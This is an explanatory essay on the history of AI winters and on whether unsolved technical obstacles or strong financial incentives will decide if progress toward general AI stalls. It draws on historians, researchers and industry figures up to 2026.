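# Have technical bottlenecks caused AI winters, and do strong incentives make another one unlikely?

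## What an AI winter is, and what the dispute is about

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for and interest in artificial intelligence (AI) fall sharply. Histories of the field usually count two. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980, and the second began around 1987 and ended in 1993, 2000 or later, depending on the history. Both followed years of large promises and large budgets. AI is now in another boom, and forecasters often ask whether a third winter is coming. Some expect the field to get stuck on something that current systems cannot do. Others think that the earlier winters had causes other than technical bottlenecks, and that people soon solve a well-known problem when the solution is worth a fortune.

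Under this definition, an AI winter can happen even if AI systems keep improving. A capability stall is a period in which the best AI systems stop improving at the tasks that matter, whatever happens to funding. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the argument about winters depends on distinguishing them.

### Four things that can fall

At least four things can drop in an AI winter: public funding, private investment, the number of people working in the field, and the rate at which capabilities improve. They have not always risen and fallen at the same time.

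The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the first winter never happened. In the 1970s, he writes, public money became scarcer at some famous laboratories, but the number of people interested in AI grew. SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, years that the usual story treats as the depth of the winter. Membership of the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

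That claim is probably a little stronger than his figures support. Joining an interest group costs far less than running a laboratory, and SIGART's bulletin later described part of the community as people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. The membership count shows that interest grew, but not that anyone was paying these people to do AI research. The definition above requires a fall in both funding and interest, so the 1970s are a doubtful case, because funding fell in some places but interest mostly did not.

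The late 1980s look much more like a winter, except on the last of the four measures. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) recounts that investors stopped backing AI start-ups, grants became harder to get, and combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Yet by the end of the 1990s a home computer could turn continuous speech into usable text, and in 1996 NCR built neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights to fit examples) into its commercial cheque-reading machines. Some of this work also went on under other names. IBM did not think of its speech research as AI, and software firms sold rule-based automation as "business logic". Counting only work labelled "AI" therefore exaggerates how much activity shrank.

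In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh mentions this in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, to warn against assuming that the Anglo-American history of AI applies to the whole world.

The choice of measure also affects the dates. *AI winter*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates the end of the second winter to 1993. Haigh describes a two-decade slump and notes that mentions of AI in English-language books were still falling in 2010. So a forecaster who predicts "another winter like the last one" could mean a winter of six years or one of twenty.

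### The 1984 panel

The usual source for the term is a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. A magazine printed it the next year as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Business was booming in 1984, but Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large military research programme, collapses, and Japan gives up on its Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer. Every start-up fails, the big companies lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said "some" people already called this condition the AI Winter, a play on "nuclear winter". He thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was very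 likely.

Later accounts attribute more to this panel than the transcript contains. *AI Winter* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, attributes the term to the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank. It also describes a domino effect in which cynicism spreads from researchers to the mass media and then to funding bodies, and credits that description to Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of the field. Other retellings attribute the domino effect to the panellists, but it is not in the printed discussion. Minsky was not on the panel, and his name comes up only because Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, had met him at a seminar earlier that week.

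Schank, who was on the panel, rejected the middle link, calling the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried instead about big companies such as Exxon and Texas Instruments, which were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had little training in the subject. He feared that these groups would produce less than their employers expected, that company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and that government support would suffer. He allowed that AI might eventually do what the companies wanted but take more years than anyone had planned for.

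John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed one of the best-known commercial AI systems of the day, doubted that disappointment leads to cuts. He considered four things customers might misjudge, namely what AI systems can do, how much training their builders need, how many projects succeed, and how rarely a finished system errs. In each case, he argued, customers would learn from the mistake and carry on, so long as a reasonable share of the systems proved useful. Ron Ohlander spoke for DARPA, the US defence research agency that had paid for much of American AI. He expected a shakeout among companies but steady or rising government funding. When someone in the audience recalled that DARPA had cut back speech research in the 1970s after a programme widely seen as a failure, Ohlander put the chance of a repeat at "nil". B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought there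 might be an "AI dusk".

Much of the worst case then came true, roughly on schedule. The man who described the scenario had thought it improbable, and the funder's representative had all but ruled it out, though one episode cannot settle how well insiders predict these things. The panellists took the trigger to be a gap between what customers expected and what they received. They treated unsolved technical problems as a background reason why systems might arrive late or fall short, and could not agree on whether funders would leave over that.

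### Chronology

Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, follows a Japanese convention and divides the history of AI into three booms, with a bust after each of the first two. The main dates are these:

- **1956:** Dartmouth workshop, the founding event of the field
- **1958:** Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predict a computer chess champion within ten years
- **1966:** ALPAC report on machine translation (United States)
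- **1969:** Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, on the limits of simple neural networks
- **1973:** Lighthill report on AI research (United Kingdom)
- **1974–1980:** first winter, by the usual dating
- **1981:** Japan announces the Fifth Generation project
- **1983:** DARPA launches the Strategic Computing Initiative
- **1984:** "Dark Ages of AI" panel
- **1986:** AI conference attendance peaks; *Nature* publishes a paper on backpropagation, a way to train neural networks with several layers
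- **1987:** the market for Lisp machines, specialised AI computers, collapses; second winter begins
- **1992:** Fifth Generation project ends
- **1997:** IBM's Deep Blue beats the chess champion Garry Kasparov
- **About 1999:** AI conference attendance reaches its low
- **2012:** AlexNet, a neural network with many layers, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT
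- **2026:** the third boom continues

### The forecast and the incentive reply

A technical bottleneck is a missing method or scarce input without which AI systems cannot improve further in some important way. The argument that a bottleneck will cause a winter is usually stated briefly. One example is *AI Winter Sets In*, an undated article on the website of DeepLearning.AI, a company that teaches machine learning. It describes a scenario in which the limits of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), such as its inability to tell causation from correlation, could discredit the whole field. It also describes a second route to a winter, in which AI companies earn much less than investors hoped.

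The table shows the obstacle argument, reconstructed in full, up to a conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The right-hand column gives the reply based on incentives. Definitions of AGI vary, and an AI timeline, a forecast of when AGI will arrive, can shift with the definition.

| Forecast | Incentive reply |
|---|---|
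| 1. AI faces obstacle X. | Granted, at least for the sake of argument. |
| 2. X will not be solved soon. | **Denied.** Everyone can see X, and great sums await whoever removes it, so many capable people will work on it until they solve it or find a way round. |
| 3. Investors will then lose patience. | Undercut. If X gives way, investors keep seeing progress and have no reason to leave on its account. |
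| 4. A winter of many years follows. | No separate objection; this premise depends on the third. |
| 5. So AGI is far off. | No longer follows. |

The forecast depends on several premises all being true, so modest doubts about each can add up to serious doubt about the whole. If, for illustration, each of the first four premises has a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. This is only the chance of a long winter by this route. Funders can also withdraw money for reasons unrelated to X, such as poor earnings, and a winter can then occur even if the first two premises are false.

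The conclusion that AGI is far off doesn't strictly require a winter. If X really does block progress and nobody gets past it, capabilities will stall and AGI will be far off even if investors keep funding research. A winter also wouldn't be enough to establish this conclusion, since speech recognition and neural networks both improved during the second winter. A forecaster who argues that AGI is decades away because funding will dry up has to explain why research would do worse this time.

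The incentive reply has its own weakness, which is that a reward attracts effort only while someone is still offering it. If investors lose patience before anyone has dealt with X, the incentive that was supposed to defeat the second premise is gone. The reply by itself includes no estimate of how long the fix will take or how long investors will wait. It also works best for a named obstacle, meaning one that someone has described in print precisely enough for others to work on. The complaint that machines lack true understanding, for example, is too vague to give an engineer much to start from.

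### Solving an obstacle and bypassing it

As worded, the second premise is about solving X. But a field can also bypass an obstacle by making progress in a way that leaves it unsolved and irrelevant. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes a clear case from the history of speech recognition.

Readers can tell that "flies" is a verb in "Time flies like an arrow" but part of a noun in "Fruit flies like a banana" because they know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. In the 1970s most AI researchers who worked on language concluded that computers would need vast amounts of this kind of background knowledge, and they tried and failed to write it in by hand. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM instead used a large body of English text to estimate how likely each word is to follow another. The text included 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed for an antitrust case.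 The group's speech recognition program used these probabilities to guess which word a speaker had meant. By 1984 it could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, although a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence until faster and cheaper computers shortened the wait.

Someone who predicted in 1977 that nobody would soon manage to write common knowledge into a computer would have been right, but would have been badly wrong to rule out dictation software for that reason. The second premise therefore has to be that X will be neither solved nor bypassed, which is harder to defend. But whether a bypass counts depends on the goal. Jelinek's system did not understand the sentences it transcribed, so a researcher who wanted understanding still faced the same obstacle. AGI requires much more than transcription, and there may be fewer ways to bypass the obstacles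 to it.

### The four disputed points

How much of the forecast survives depends on four questions, all of them at least partly open to evidence.

1. **What caused the past winters?** If funders left because researchers had run into technical obstacles, the third and fourth premises have precedents. If they left over politics, budgets or bad products, the precedents are weaker than they seem.
2. **Does money buy technical solutions?** The incentive reply assumes that it does, and reasonably fast. Other technologies have had rich rewards waiting for them too, and their record is a test of the assumption.
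3. **What became of the obstacles that critics named for deep learning?** This is the closest evidence on the second premise, because it concerns the methods now in use and a period in which money was plentiful.
4. **Can the money run out anyway?** Investors might leave while systems are still improving, if the improvement costs more than it earns. A winter of that kind would need no obstacle at all.

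## The view that unsolved technical problems can stall AI for decades

People defend the premise that an obstacle will last in two ways. The more familiar argument is that researchers have announced several times that human-level AI was near, and each time the methods of the day had limits they had not anticipated. The other is that the obstacles that matter most are ones nobody has described yet, in which case no company can offer a reward for removing them. Pointing to strong incentives is a weaker reply to the second argument, because that reply works best for problems everyone can see.

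### A record of overconfidence

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), describes a cycle that has repeated since the 1950s. A breakthrough leads researchers to predict rapid progress, governments and companies fund the work, progress stalls, and the money and jobs disappear. Many such predictions have failed. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a simple early neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see and reproduce itself. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. In 2016 Business Insider predicted ten million self-driving cars by 2020.

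Mitchell traces many of the disappointments to brittleness, a system's tendency to fail in situations its builders did not prepare it for. Expert systems, the commercial AI programs of the 1980s, consisted of rules that human specialists supplied. The specialists never wrote down the common sense they also relied on, because they did not know they were using it. Deep learning systems are brittle because they often learn shortcuts, statistical associations that produce right answers on the training data for the wrong reasons.

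She blames the overconfidence on four fallacies. One is treating success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. People described the chess computer Deep Blue and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as such steps. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

Another mistake is to assume that whatever people find easy will be easy for machines. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a deep learning pioneer, suggested that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. But recognising a face or crossing a crowded room relies on perceptual and motor skills that evolved over a very long time, and we don't notice how much work they involve. Chess, which people find hard, turned out to be comparatively easy for computers.

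The third fallacy concerns the names researchers give to programs and tests. Drew McDermott, who later opened the 1984 panel, complained in 1976 that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" misleads himself first of all. He proposed calling it "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still persuade anyone that it understood something. Mitchell applies this to benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare systems. By 2021 programs had outscored people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", and news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were becoming better readers than humans. Mitchell points out that programs could score well on many of these tests by exploiting statistical regularities in the material.

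Finally, Mitchell questions the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain and could exist without a body. Her main example is Simon and Allen Newell's hypothesis that a system for manipulating symbols, such as a digital computer, has everything general intelligence requires.

These are good reasons to distrust an optimist's confidence, but much weaker reasons to forecast a long stall, since a badly argued prediction can still come true. Some of the examples also look weaker now. In mid-2021, Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected. The following year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had developed from the GPT-3 line of models. It is now hard to argue that GPT-3 was no step at all towards more general systems, however far there is still to go.

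She also quotes McDermott's worst case from the 1984 panel as a warning about a recurring cycle, though he thought that outcome unlikely. The claim that stalled progress drives funders away is based on only two winters, one of them doubtful.

### Formal limits on the older methods

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) tries to make the loose notion of brittleness more precise. It argues that the leading methods before each winter were fragile because they faced limits that mathematicians can state exactly and prove.

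The simplest of the limits comes from Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*. A perceptron with two inputs multiplies each input by a weight (w₁ and w₂), adds a constant b, and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. Suppose that each input is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and that the perceptron should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is on, a function called XOR. The weights then have to meet four conditions:

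- neither input on: b < 0
- only the first on: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second on: w₂ + b > 0
- both on: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Subtracting b from both sides leaves w₁ + w₂ + b > −b, and −b is positive because b is negative. So w₁ + w₂ + b is positive, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights gets all four cases right, and the best a perceptron of this kind can do is three out of four.

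A second layer removes the problem. One intermediate unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are on, and the output unit turns on when only the first of these fires. But someone still has to find the weights. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that even for a network with two intermediate units, deciding whether suitable weights exist is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to be fast in every case, though the cases engineers meet may still be easy.

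Deeper networks also have the problem of vanishing gradients. Backpropagation sends a correction signal backwards from layer to layer. If units respond to their inputs through the logistic function, as was common at the time, each layer multiplies the signal by at most one quarter, ignoring the weights. After ten layers, at most about a millionth of the signal remains, so the early layers hardly learn.

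A lack of data can be just as severe a bottleneck. In 1982, Charles Stone worked out the fastest rate at which any method can learn a function that is assumed only to be reasonably smooth. For functions smooth enough to have one derivative, his result implies that halving the squared error takes about 64 times as much data with ten input variables, and about two thousand trillion times as much with a hundred.

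Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar sort such results into limits on what a class of systems can represent, on the computation it needs, and on the data it needs. They say a paradigm, the family of methods that most of a field works within, is in a "winter regime" when at least two of these three limits bind at once under realistic budgets. The theorems are all older work, and the two authors describe the proposition that joins them as a reorganisation of known results. They describe the links they draw to modern developments as interpretation after the fact. They also deny that the theorems by themselves caused the winters, which they attribute in part to economics, hardware and the sociology of research.

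Even this careful version probably claims too much when it presents the formal limits as a necessary condition for the winters. No theorem about perceptrons can establish that the winters could not have happened without those limits, because that is a claim about why funders acted as they did.

The definition may also cover too many cases. Training a neural network is still intractable in the worst case. AlexNet, the ImageNet winner of 2012, had far more adjustable weights than training images, so the classical guarantees about data were of little use to its builders. On a loose reading, deep learning therefore met two of the three conditions at the start of its greatest boom. A stricter reading would require the limits to cause visible problems in practice, but an observer would have to look for those problems because the theorems alone don't predict them.

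The pessimist's best evidence from this history may be how long progress took. Minsky and Papert precisely described the limit of single-layer networks in 1969. *Nature* published its paper on backpropagation 17 years later, and another 26 years passed before AlexNet. An optimist can answer that neural networks attracted little money for much of that time, so this case hardly tests the effect of a large reward.

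### Scaling in 2026

A forecast of a stall based on this record must also identify an obstacle to the present boom. The one people usually cite is the end of scaling, the practice of improving AI models by training them with more computing power and data. The most prominent recent statement of this view is in *AI Goes Mainstream*, published on 10 November 2026. It is the third report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years.

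Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports that the AI100 panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that it is now running into constraints on data and computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that new, high-quality data is in short supply and that the panel considers computing power for the most capable models too expensive.

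Constantin reports that the panel expects the field to get around the obstacle and make further gains through better algorithms, more modestly sized models, and more computation on each question a model answers. The panel also writes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. Constantin's headline about running out of road therefore applies more to one method than to the panel's view of the field.

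The shortages may not be equally serious. In its *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence found that synthetic (computer-generated) data was still not replacing real data in pre-training, the first and broadest phase of a model's training. That agrees with the panel. But the institute also found that the computing power used for training had continued to rise, so high costs had not yet stopped companies from using more of it.

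A pessimist could still read the panel's findings as an early sign of a stall. If the old method has become too expensive, further progress depends heavily on whether the replacements work as well, and the panel is only forecasting that they will sustain progress. The panel describes AI as already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development. This fits one of Mitchell's points, since none of these fields requires a machine to navigate a physical space such as a kitchen.

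Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks AI progress could stall but considers it unlikely. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* quotes him telling The Guardian that there was a "clear possibility" the field would hit a wall, meaning an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly. He thought this could cause a financial crash, because many investors count on advances continuing at about the current pace. In a later interview, which CBS News published as *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he described progress towards intelligent machines as very rapid and said that some people were still in denial about it. Bengio now wants companies to stop developing more capable AI, so he has no commercial reason to promote its progress, although campaigning for a halt does give him other reasons to stress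 it.

If the argument from the record is right, gains should slow within a few years as the data and money for scaling run short. Systems should keep failing in situations unlike their training data, and the target dates that AI companies now announce should pass unmet, as Simon's did. Several more years of steady gains on unfamiliar tasks, even with little new text left for developers to find, would be strong evidence against the argument. The evidence from 2026 leans against it, because the AI100 panel reports both the constraints and an unprecedented pace of development. But a constraint that has only begun to limit progress might not show in the results yet.

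### Obstacles that nobody has identified

Bengio described to The Guardian a possible wall that nobody foresees. That possibility is central to an argument by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, who criticises two intuitions that lead people to expect AGI soon.

Some people have the "no blockers" intuition. They cannot think of anything that would stop current systems from developing into AGI, so they conclude that nothing will. Others think "we just need X", where X is a missing piece such as a lasting memory, and expect AGI shortly after an engineer supplies it. Both groups treat the obstacles they can see as the only ones, but others may remain after those are removed.

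This would matter less in a mature branch of engineering such as bridge design, where a good theory lets designers list most of what might go wrong. Nobody has a comparable theory of general intelligence, so researchers often learn what a system lacks by building it and watching it fail. Introspection doesn't help much either, since people are least aware of what their minds do best, according to a remark by Minsky that Mitchell quotes.

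The history of neural networks fits this description. In 1969 the visible obstacle was that one layer of units could not represent functions like XOR. More layers could represent them, but researchers then needed a practical way to find the weights, which backpropagation provided. In the early 1990s Sepp Hochreiter, and later Bengio and colleagues, analysed why the training signal faded in deep networks. Better training methods were not enough by themselves, and Mitchell also credits the success of deep learning to huge datasets from the web and to fast parallel chips. Although another layer was enough to represent XOR, it took about four decades from 1970 for neural networks to succeed at recognising photographs.

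The same thing happened with expert systems on a smaller scale. Their builders needed rules from specialists, and discovered how much the specialists had left out only after getting those rules.

Suppose researchers have overcome three obstacles and found another after each one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few trials, then gives a one in five chance that the next obstacle is the last. This is a rough illustration because the result depends on how one divides history into obstacles. It also ignores how long each obstacle took to overcome and how useful the systems became along the way. Still, one in five is much lower than the near-certainty implied by "we just need X".

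If Benson-Tilsen is right, the incentive reply is somewhat weaker, because a company cannot offer a reward for solving a problem that nobody can describe. It can still pay for open-ended research and for large trials that reveal hidden problems sooner. But the delay includes the time needed to discover the problem as well as to solve it. A large enough reward for solving a known problem might even draw people away from looking for unknown ones.

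A serious weakness of the argument is that after any advance, its supporters can say that unseen obstacles remain, and nothing short of AGI could prove them wrong. The argument also gives no way to estimate how long an unseen obstacle would last. One might hold up the field for thirty years, while another might be solved by the first graduate student who notices it. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AGI is nearly certain to arrive within a few years, but a much weaker reason to believe that it is decades away.

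### Learning on the job, physical data and missing records

Other critics are more specific about what today's systems lack. That helps the argument that strong incentives make another winter unlikely, because researchers can target an obstacle once critics have described it precisely.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that nobody can turn an imitation learner into a continual learner. An imitation learner is a system trained to reproduce what someone else does, much as language models are trained to predict text that people have written. A continual learner keeps changing as it gains experience, building on what it has already learned. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights when they release it. After that, the model can use the text in front of it, but reading that text doesn't change the weights.

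A chess example shows why imitation might not be enough. Suppose a program starts by playing random moves and improves by playing against itself, adjusting its weights after every game. An engineer records its first million games and trains a second program to imitate them. The second program can reproduce the first program's play at any stage of the recording. The engineer then asks the second program to play as the first would after ten million games.

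In general, the only way to find out how the first program would play by then is to run nine million more rounds of games and adjustments. The imitator's weights no longer change, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those adjustments within the ordinary computation it does to choose a move. Similarly, a model that imitates people may write like many existing scientists, but imitation can't give it the understanding that one of them would gain from five years on a problem nobody has studied before.

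This is a strong argument against pure imitation, but current AI systems do more than imitate. Developers also train them by rewarding success at tasks, can give them a store of notes to consult, and can train them again on their recent experience. Whether the argument applies to these systems depends on whether such additions can build up knowledge over years, as a person's learning does, or only make up for the lack of it on short projects. If they can build it up, Byrnes may be right about imitation without having found anything that stops the field.

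Yann LeCun thinks the problem is what developers train AI on. He shares the credit for modern neural networks with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and was until recently chief AI scientist at Meta. According to Landymore, LeCun thinks truly advanced AI will require a new kind of system, a "world model" that learns from physical data and not only from language. He had not softened his position by September 2026, when the French publication Alliancy, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

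LeCun's view resembles Mitchell's remarks about perception and the body, but his prediction concerns only one family of systems, language models. If they stall and world models succeed, he will have been right, and AGI could still arrive early. His position implies a stall of decades only if the alternative also takes decades to develop, and he is a poor source for that claim. He and Bengio both helped invent deep learning but disagree about how well things are going, so having helped invent it doesn't settle where it leads.

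The "Goodhart Singularity" argument is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. It holds that much of the data AI developers need will not exist until they deploy AI. Jelinek's speech group at IBM could learn from legal documents because IBM had already transcribed them for another purpose. No such archive shows what happens when AI agents run a company's purchasing department for two years, how suppliers learn to exploit them, or which of their mistakes turn out to be expensive.

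Until such records exist, developers have to train on substitutes, such as simulated offices and test questions. A model can become good at the substitutes without becoming good at the job, which is an example of Goodhart's law. A company with more money can build more substitutes, but it cannot get the second year's records during the first year. This limits what incentives can do, and developers may be well aware of it.

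The argument is not a very convincing reason to expect a stall lasting decades. In a statement quoted by Constantin, Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor who chaired the AI100 panel, described general-purpose AI tools as an everyday reality for millions of people. Their use produces some of the missing data, even if part of it stays private or goes out of date as workplaces change. The argument seems to better support a forecast of uneven progress. AI should improve quickly at programming, because a test can show within seconds whether code works. It should improve more slowly at management and much of medicine, where the results of a decision may take years to appear. An AI system that managed a business well over several years without learning from records of past decisions and their results would be strong evidence against the argument.

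If language models came to handle unfamiliar physical situations as well as people do, without relying on a new kind of system, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's claim. Byrnes's argument implies that a model with frozen weights should fall further behind people the longer a project lasts and the further the project moves from the training data. It would count against his argument if such a model worked in a new field for months and kept building on its own discoveries.

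Benson-Tilsen's more general argument is harder to test because it is compatible with rising benchmark scores. If it is right, researchers would keep solving known problems while AI systems still depended on people for large parts of most jobs, for reasons nobody had listed beforehand. Several years in which developers solved the known problems and no important new ones appeared would be evidence against it. Supporters could make the test fairer by writing down now which tasks they expect the next few generations of systems to fail.

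## The view that strong incentives get known problems solved

Yann LeCun's complaint about language models has already attracted a good deal of money. After leaving Meta he launched a start-up, AMI Labs, to build the kind of system he thinks is missing. Transformer, an AI news site, reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) that AMI Labs raised over $1 billion without any plans to generate revenue. People who think incentives make a long stall unlikely expect something like this to happen whenever a critic describes a serious obstacle clearly. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

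1. A clear description of an obstacle tells researchers what current systems lack.
2. Whoever supplies it can expect a large reward, so investors and talented people move towards the problem.
3. Many groups try different routes at once.
4. Only one of them has to succeed.
5. A bypass counts as success.
6. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, so there is something to find.

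Much depends on the third and fourth steps. Suppose ten groups each have a 15 percent chance of success, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 40 percent chance of being false, and all ten fail if it is. The chance that at least one succeeds drops to 0.6 × 0.80, or about 48 percent. Adding more groups that share the assumption cannot raise it above 60 percent, so the chance of success depends heavily on how different the groups' ideas are.

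### Brains as evidence that a solution exists

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from the example of the human brain in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page titled *But won't we run out of data*, they point out that people learn from far less data than AI models need and run on about 100 watts, so both kinds of efficiency must be possible in principle. If AI companies run out of data, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a delay only until someone invents methods that need less. They add that humanity has a good record when it puts its best minds and resources into something it knows is possible.

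They also cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Over eleven years, that amounts to a roughly 90,000-fold reduction. Researchers can clearly find large savings when they have a reason to look, but this estimate concerns computing power, and the first shortage discussed is of data.

People can know that something is possible and still have little idea how long it will take. Nuclear fusion powers the stars, but nobody sells electricity from a fusion plant yet. The claim about humanity's record is also hard to assess without a list of failures to compare with the successes.

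Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed another problem with the comparison with brains in early 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A language model starts training with random weights, while a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Amodei suggested that training a model is somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. If so, people don't show that a mind can start from nothing and learn from very little data, and engineers may have to provide much of what evolution provided.

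Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers not to expect another AI winter, arguing that the earlier winters came when funding was public. They leave out the private investors who abandoned AI start-ups in the late 1980s. They allow that AI techniques might reach some limit. They regard superintelligence as a mortal danger and would welcome a delay, so they have no commercial reason to play down that possibility.

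### The data shortage and the missing blockers

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the shortage of training text. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he accepted that developers were running out. Meta had trained its model Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, held over 100 trillion, but removing duplicates cut that to 30 trillion. Developers could train on the same text several times, though research suggested that this stopped helping after about sixteen passes. Without something new, he wrote, the field would plateau despite its massive investments.

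He expected something new because few people had yet tried hard to make models learn more from each page. Training on ever more text had worked, so they had little reason to try. Once the shortage of text became a problem, he thought, all the leading companies would put billions of dollars and their best people on it. In a footnote he valued a threefold gain in computing efficiency at tens of billions of dollars or more. A company that planned to spend $60 billion on computers, for example, could get the same result for $20 billion.

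Aschenbrenner also had a rough idea of the solution. A model in training skims a maths textbook once, very fast, whereas a student reads a few pages, discusses them with friends and tries the exercises, getting some wrong before the material makes sense. Developers could let models practise in a similar way, on material the models generate themselves. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first learned from human games and then played millions against itself. Even so, Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall, because nobody had yet publicly shown how to do the same for language.

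Aschenbrenner explained why the problem had received little attention and named methods that might work, so his prediction was more careful than a simple claim that money solves problems. A critic can test the same reasoning on another obstacle by asking whether people have already tried hard to remove it. If they have, the largest part of his argument does not apply.

Amodei relies more on past experience. In November 2024, he said that "we are rapidly running out of truly convincing blockers" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He recalled hearing that models could manage grammar but not meaning, and sentences but not paragraphs. More recently, he had heard that data would run out or that models couldn't reason. Each time, he said, either developers had found a way around the problem or making models larger had solved it.

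In the same interview, he called his view a hunch and said he could still imagine worlds in which powerful AI takes a hundred years. He joked that people would crop out his caveats. He also said that models might stop improving "for a reason we don't understand", in which case researchers might need a new design. That concession matters because Benson-Tilsen's criticism of the "no blockers" intuition applies directly to the famous remark.

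Amodei also has an interest in sounding confident. *The Data Wall is Important*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI seems sure of getting past the data shortage and Anthropic doesn't, so investors and customers favour OpenAI. Executives' statements about obstacles are therefore poor evidence, although executives may know about unpublished research that outsiders don't.

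By early 2026 Amodei was applying both halves of the incentive argument to continual learning. He saw a good chance that developers would solve it within a year or two, but he also thought they might not need to, because a model can already read a million tokens at once, which he compared to days or weeks of human reading. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that this limit had barely grown in about two years and that models reportedly get worse as the text gets longer. Amodei called that an engineering problem. If Byrnes is right, this workaround may work for a project of several weeks but fail for one of several years.

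### How much of a new paradigm?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants the critics more than Amodei does. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) he supposes that AGI does need a new paradigm, and asks how much of one. He lists the main discoveries behind current models:

| Date | Discovery |
|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning |
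| 2017 | The transformer, the network design that large language models use |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained with human feedback |
| 2024 | Models that reason step by step before answering |

Alexander describes AI methods as an evolutionary tree and asks where the branch leading to AGI would split off. He thinks AGI will almost certainly use neural networks and probably deep learning. LeCun objects to the transformer branch, which began in 2017, so in his view the field may need one more discovery about as large as the transformer.

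Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In a common version of the rule, a wait that has already lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of lasting at least *s* more. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of waiting more than three further years for an equally large discovery is 9/12, or 75 percent, and the chance that one comes sooner is 25 percent. For a discovery as large as deep learning, which he dates to sixteen years ago, there is a 25 percent chance of one within a little over five years. These results match the figures he gives, and his median waits are nine and sixteen years.

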